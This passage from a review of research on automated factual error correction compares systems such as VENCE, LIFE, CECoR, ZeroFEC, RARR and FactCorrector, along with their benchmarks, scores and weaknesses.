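Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 correction notices from the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei by type of error. In 121 cases the newspaper had printed a wrong word, most often a name. Another 79 involved numbers, dates or units, 30 required rewriting a whole phrase, and four were grammatical. Many of the errors were easy to miss, such as "Washington State" for "Oregon State" or "per barrel" for "per gallon".

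FEVER's swaps also produce wrong names and numbers, but its negations have no category of their own among the newspaper errors. The closest is a group of 14 mix-ups between opposites, such as "employment" for "unemployment".

Iwamoto and colleagues also tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could find the wrong words in an article without looking anything up. Its F1 score was 52.0% on artificial errors that imitated the common types in the notices, but only 16.9% on 147 of the real errors. This was a test of detection in Japanese, so it doesn't show how well a correction system with evidence would do. Errors in published newspaper articles may also be unusually hard to find, since editors had already missed them. Still, the drop shows that artificial errors can be much easier to find than real ones, even when both are of the same types.

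FEVER's swaps may be closer to the errors of language models. Iwamoto and colleagues examined 620 false answers from two benchmarks of model-written text. Typical errors replaced a name with another of the same kind or a number with another of the same length. Only one answer had a wrong unit, a wrong number of digits, or a Japanese character confused with another that sounds the same. But most of the answers came from a benchmark for which researchers had prompted the model to make things up.

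Some of FEVER's true claims are odd as well. Santra and colleagues list faults in the data, including "Exit the King is by man", which the dataset treats as correct. Their system named the playwright, Eugène Ionesco, and scored 28.29. In 2021, Thorne and Vlachos had said that their own system corrected the same claim appropriately by adding the author's name. Other claims, such as "Shut Up is a title", are too vague to be worth checking. Santra and colleagues think such claims resemble the ambiguous ones a system would meet in practice, but it's hard to imagine anyone wanting to check the "Shut Up" claim. They don't estimate how common these faults are, so the effect on the scores is unclear.

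## Better ways to find the error, and correcting text written by language models

The 2021 method can fail at the masking step, because the corrector usually copies any error that the masker misses. Later researchers still trained their systems without reference corrections, but they tried not to depend on a single guess about where the error is.

### Making many small edits

Chen and colleagues built VENCE, which proposes about 20 edits in sequence. Each edit replaces or deletes a word or a whole name, or inserts text next to it. VENCE most often picks the words that most strongly affect a fact verification model's "supported" score. A T5 model generates the new wording from the evidence.

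VENCE then decides whether to keep the edit. It gives each version *x* of the claim an energy, where lower is better:

*E(x)* = −log *P*(words of *x*) − log *P*(supported | *x*, evidence) + number of words changed

The first term measures fluency, using BERT's prediction for each word. The second comes from the verification model, and the third counts differences from the original claim. VENCE normally keeps an edit that lowers the energy. If an edit raises the energy by *d*, VENCE keeps it with probability *e*^(−*d*), so that it can still escape from a dead end. (The full rule, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, also adjusts for how likely the system was to propose the edit and its reverse.)

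If an edit raises the probability of support from 0.1 to 0.9 and doesn't affect fluency, the second term falls by ln 9, or about 2.2. This is enough to offset the penalty for changing two words but not three.

Given "One True Thing is a German film", VENCE first tried "a film", then "a drama film", and reached "an American film" in the seventh round, which matches the reference. No term in the energy function favors specific answers, so another run might have ended with "a film".

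Removing the verification model lowered VENCE's SARI score by about 13 points from 53.6. Extra attempts alone don't explain VENCE's improvement over the 2021 method. When Chen and colleagues had that method write 20 candidates and picked the best with the same verification model, its SARI rose only from 47.8 to 49.2. Their raters found that VENCE corrected 74.7% of 100 claims, compared with 55.3% for the 2021 method. This is a good result given that VENCE's verification model labels only 72% of FEVER claims correctly.

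### Inventing errors to learn from

LIFE, the system of He and colleagues, learns to write errors, inserts them into true claims, and trains a corrector on the resulting pairs of false and true claims. For example, it turned "The Second Punic War ended in 201 BC" into three false claims, which said "began in 201 BC", "ended in 218 BC" and "ended in 201 AD". LIFE uses no masker at test time. The corrector receives the whole false claim with the evidence, so it can change any word.

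LIFE still uses masks to make its training data, but the best combination is the reverse of the one Thorne found. Heuristic masks worked better for teaching the model to write errors, and random masks worked better when the trained model wrote errors into true claims. This combination scored 65.6 on SARI, compared with 58.5 for the reverse. While the model is learning, the mask has to cover the error, or the model has no error to write. Afterwards, random masks produce a wider variety of errors. In LIFE, a badly placed mask spoils a training example instead of a correction, and filters remove some of the bad examples.

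LIFE, which trains on invented errors, stopped improving at about 4,000 pairs, while a corrector trained on FECDATA's own pairs kept improving until it had used them all.

Three raters judged the outputs for 50 claims:

| System | Evidence | Grammatical | Supported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, supervised | Gold | 100% | 89.3% | 86.7% |
| ChatGPT, shown eight examples | Retrieved | 92.0% | 90.0% | 42.0% |
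| LIFE | Retrieved | 99.3% | 68.7% | 58.7% |

LIFE copied fewer extra facts than ChatGPT, but the evidence did not support almost a third of LIFE's sentences. ChatGPT would be a better choice for an editor who minds false statements more than unnecessary ones.

LIFE's lead in corrections is also less certain than it looks. He and colleagues report the difference as significant at the 0.01 level, but the percentages come from 150 judgements, three on each of 50 claims. A simple test that treats all the judgements as independent gives a p-value of about 0.003. With one judgement per claim, the same percentages would give about 0.09.

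Zhu and colleagues applied the idea of invented errors to claims that combine several facts. Their system, CECoR, has a language model break a true claim into steps: questions to answer, facts to verify, and a conclusion to draw. It then corrupts one step, for example by negating a fact or swapping an answer, and turns the steps back into a sentence. Filters keep the result only if it is fluent, still needs at least two steps of reasoning, and contradicts the evidence.

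One of their test claims is that, of José Echegaray and Graham Swift, Echegaray has the narrower scope of profession. According to the evidence, Echegaray was an engineer and mathematician, while Swift is a writer. A system can correct the claim by changing "narrower" or by replacing Echegaray's name with Swift's. LIFE changed nothing. GPT-4o-mini changed "narrower" to "wider" but also inserted "not", so its sentence was still false. The version of CECoR with reinforcement learning correctly replaced the name.

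CECoR had an advantage on this dataset, HOVER, because Zhu and colleagues made the false test claims with the same method they used for its training data. A fairer test is to train the systems only on HOVER and test them on FECDATA. In that test, GPT-4o-mini, used as the judge, scored the T5-base version of CECoR at 0.41 and LIFE, which also uses T5-base, at 0.26. So CECoR seems to help with errors unlike those it was trained on.

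### Trying every phrase

ZeroFEC, by Huang and colleagues, treats every phrase as a possible error. It takes each noun, verb, name, negation or other phrase in a claim and writes a question that the phrase would answer. A second model answers the questions from the evidence, and a third turns each question and answer into a statement. For the claim that *Fuller House* won't air on Netflix, one question is "Does Fuller House air on Netflix?" The second model answers "Yes", and the third turns this into "Fuller House airs on Netflix."

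This produces many candidates, most of them about parts of the claim that were right. ZeroFEC scores each candidate by adding a measure of how strongly the evidence supports it, from a model called DocNLI, to a measure of how many words it shares with the claim. The original claim is also a candidate, so the system can leave a true claim unchanged.

ZeroFEC needs no training on corrections, but it uses three to four times as much time and memory as systems of similar size. Raters judged 79.7% of its outputs on FEVER faithful, compared with 41.2% for the 2021 method, though they did not check whether the outputs fixed the error. Huang and colleagues examined 50 incorrect outputs and traced most of them to the scores from DocNLI, which the system uses to choose among candidate corrections.

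Mask-to-Correct, by Santra and colleagues, has the same difficulty. It masks up to ten phrases, one at a time, and asks a large language model to correct each masked version using retrieved passages. It then chooses a candidate much as ZeroFEC does. For the false claim "The Giver is a TV show", one candidate was the correct "The Giver is a film". DocNLI scored the true sentence at 0.997 and the false one at 0.975. Because these scores were so close, the overlap score determined the choice, and the system kept the false claim.

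The extended version, Mask-to-Correct+, repeats the process with four search methods and takes a majority vote. For the claim "One Dance was by a Mexican", one method found a page on the Mexican Hat Dance, while another found the song by Drake, a Canadian. Voting can make up for a bad search, but it can also reject a correct answer. For a claim about the number of Mormons, one candidate had the right figure of 15,882,417, but the majority vote chose 64,123.

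The vote hardly seems worth the extra time. With the language model Qwen, it raised SARI on FEVER from 50.4, the score with the best single search method, to 50.7, but lowered it on scientific claims from 41.7 to 38.5. It also increased the time needed to process the FEVER test set from 10.2 hours to 37.5.

### What newer models can do

General-purpose language models have since caught up with most of these specialised systems. On FEVEROUS, another dataset of claims that need several facts to check, Zhu and colleagues compared LIFE and CECoR with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. GPT-4o-mini was given the evidence but no examples or special training. The scores below come from two judges that were not used to train CECoR.

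| System | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| LIFE | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| CECoR, 3 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Zhu and colleagues tested no stronger general model, so these results probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do.

Giving GPT-4o-mini examples of corrections did not clearly help. On HOVER, eight examples raised its SARI from 52.2 to 58.6, but the scores from all three judges fell, with Gemini's dropping from 0.85 to 0.81. The examples may have led the model to imitate the wording of the references more than to correct errors.

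Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write about 32,000 corrected claims for *VERITAS*, a benchmark of 25,000 claims that professional fact-checkers have reviewed, many of them with images or videos. The models worked from an explanation of what was wrong with each original. The researchers added the corrections to balance the benchmark, because fact-checkers mostly review false claims, and only about 0.3% of the reviews yielded a claim that was acceptable as it stood.

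A panel of four models then checked the corrections and rejected only 0.6% as still false, misleading or unclear. The panel disagreed too much about another 9.9%. A different check caused the largest loss, 23.1%, when language models removed corrections that people would be unlikely to share, such as irrelevant or overly specific ones. The 0.6% may be too low, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also on the panel. But human annotators agreed with the panel's broad verdict on 97.5% of a sample of 204 claims from the benchmark.

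The models worked from an expert's explanation, which is much easier than having to find evidence. With this help, they rarely failed to write a true sentence. A more common failure was writing a true sentence that nobody would have a reason to post. For example, "France is in Europe" is a good correction but would be an odd social media post.

### From single claims to whole passages

Researchers were already correcting machine-written text before the 2021 paper. In *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* (2020), Meng Cao and colleagues trained a corrector to fix summaries after another model wrote them. They made its training data by altering correct text, and LIFE later used a similar approach. The corrector uses the summarized article as evidence, so it doesn't need to search for any.

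Huang and colleagues tried two later summary-repair systems on FEVER, and both scored well below ZeroFEC on SARI. One had learned to remove errors by shortening the text. Cutting a wrong name from a summary may still leave a useful sentence, but cutting one from a claim of nine or ten words can remove the claim's main point.

The 2021 paper most clearly influenced the correction of model-written text through *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), which cites it as an inspiration and tests its system as a baseline. RARR takes a passage from any language model and uses PaLM, a large Google model, to write questions about each part. It searches the web for each question and keeps the most relevant snippet. PaLM then compares the passage with each snippet in turn and edits the passage only if the two disagree.

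In one of the examples that show PaLM what to do, a passage says that people's nostrils switch about every 45 minutes during sleep. The search finds a study that puts the interval at about two hours, and the edit changes only that figure. RARR rejects very large edits. It also returns up to five snippets as a report, so readers can check the text.

Gao and colleagues score the result on attribution and preservation. Attribution is the share of sentences that human raters judge to be fully supported by the snippets. It corresponds to the 2021 requirement that evidence support the correction, but Thorne required each correction to make sense on its own, whereas RARR's raters see the surrounding text. A sentence such as "Its bite sometimes requires medical attention" can therefore be accepted in a passage about a spider.

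Preservation takes the place of the requirement to address the error without adding anything unrelated. Raters first decide whether the new text *y* fully keeps the intent of the original *x*. If not, the score is 0. If so, it depends on how many characters have changed:

Preservation = max(1 − edit distance(*x*, *y*) / length(*x*), 0)

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn *x* into *y*. Neither score needs a reference correction, so researchers can use both on any kind of text.

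The formula suits passages better than single claims. Changing "France is in North America" to "France is in Europe" takes 11 character edits in a 26-character claim, which scores 0.58 if raters accept the intent. Inserting "not" scores 0.85, although it tells the reader less. In a passage ten times as long, the same edits would score 0.96 and 0.98.

By these measures, RARR was far less disruptive than its predecessors. It kept the original intent more than 90% of the time, compared with 6–40% for the 2021 system and LaMDA, a Google dialogue model that also revises its answers. The comparison puts the 2021 system at a disadvantage because, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it was trained on single Wikipedia-based sentences and was not designed for dialogue or chains of reasoning.

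### Splitting a long answer and putting it back together

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and newer systems usually begin by separating them. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into short statements, replaces pronouns with names, and retrieves evidence for each statement. It then links statements and evidence in a graph, where each link represents support or contradiction and has a probability.

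The system uses the graph to calculate the probability that each statement is true. It labels a statement true if the probability is above 0.5, false if it is below 0.5, and unverified if it is exactly 0.5. A language model receives the original answer, the false and unverified statements, and the relevant evidence, and rewrites the whole answer. The process repeats until factual precision, the share of statements that are supported, reaches a target or stops rising.

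Rewriting the whole answer should help keep it coherent. For example, one of RARR's test passages says that Mount Wycheproof is 70 metres high and that Edmund Hillary climbed Everest, and concludes that Wycheproof would be easy for Hillary to climb. If a correction made Wycheproof higher than Everest, that conclusion would have to change too, even though no web page contradicts it.

Factual precision also has a weakness, because a system can raise it by deleting unsupported statements. If two of five statements have support, removing the other three raises precision from 40% to 100%. FactCorrector removes statements it cannot verify, so Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also measure how many supported statements remain. They report that their system improves precision while keeping answers relevant.

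However, their evaluation of FactCorrector is not fully independent. FactReasoner, the program that finds errors for FactCorrector, also calculates the precision scores, and FactCorrector itself produced corrections for VELI5, the new dataset they test it on. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from FactCorrector's agreement with its own checker.

Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *CAAFC*, also split claims and conversations into short statements, but their system writes an explanation instead of rewriting the text. The explanation should point out each error, correct it and link to a source. A scoring program gives up to two points for finding the errors, two for correcting them and three for the links, and the system revises any explanation that scores below four. An explanation with perfect links that finds only some of the errors would reach four without correcting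 anything. Most explanations scored six or seven, so this may rarely matter.

CAAFC's performance on generated dialogue is less clear. For their main dialogue test, Eldifrawi and colleagues switched off the modules that write and improve explanations, so the test measured only detection. CAAFC, running on the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, had a macro F1 of 0.684, practically the same as GPT-5.2's 0.682.

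The splitting step can introduce errors too. Eldifrawi and colleagues illustrate splitting with "Earth is a blue, flat star", which they divide into "Earth is blue", "Earth is a star" and "Earth is round". The last should presumably be "Earth is flat", but a system that made the same mistake would check a true statement instead of the false one in the original claim.

FactCorrector, CAAFC and VERITAS resemble the 2021 work but don't appear to build on it. Their discussions of earlier research don't mention the paper, and none of them uses FECDATA. VENCE, LIFE, ZeroFEC, Mask-to-Correct and CECoR all cite the paper and use its data.

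### Leaving true text alone

Most statements in a long answer may be true, so a corrector that changes too much can do more harm than good. RARR edits only after finding a disagreement between the text and the evidence, and FactCorrector discards a rewrite that does not raise precision. Both safeguards depend on correctly identifying true statements.

The VERITAS results suggest that models often fail to do this from memory. Rothermel and colleagues had models rate claims from −1 (false or misleading) to 1 (acceptable), and measured the mean squared error of the ratings. A model that always answered 0, meaning "not sure", would have an error of about 1.

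| Model | Web search | Error on acceptable claims | Error on false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 1.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Without search, Gemini did worse on acceptable claims than if it had always answered "not sure". A corrector that relied on these answers would rewrite many true sentences. Search greatly reduced the problem for both models.

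Newer evidence can also mislead a system. Eldifrawi and colleagues tested the claim that the US Surgeon General previously said masks were not effective in preventing the public from catching coronavirus. The dataset labels this claim true. Three language models labelled it false after they were given a later source, which explains that officials discouraged the public from wearing masks in early 2020 and then reversed this advice. Eldifrawi and colleagues treat the dataset's evidence as outdated, but the original label still looks right, because the reversal doesn't change what the Surgeon General said earlier. A corrector that followed the three models would have replaced a true statement with a false one.
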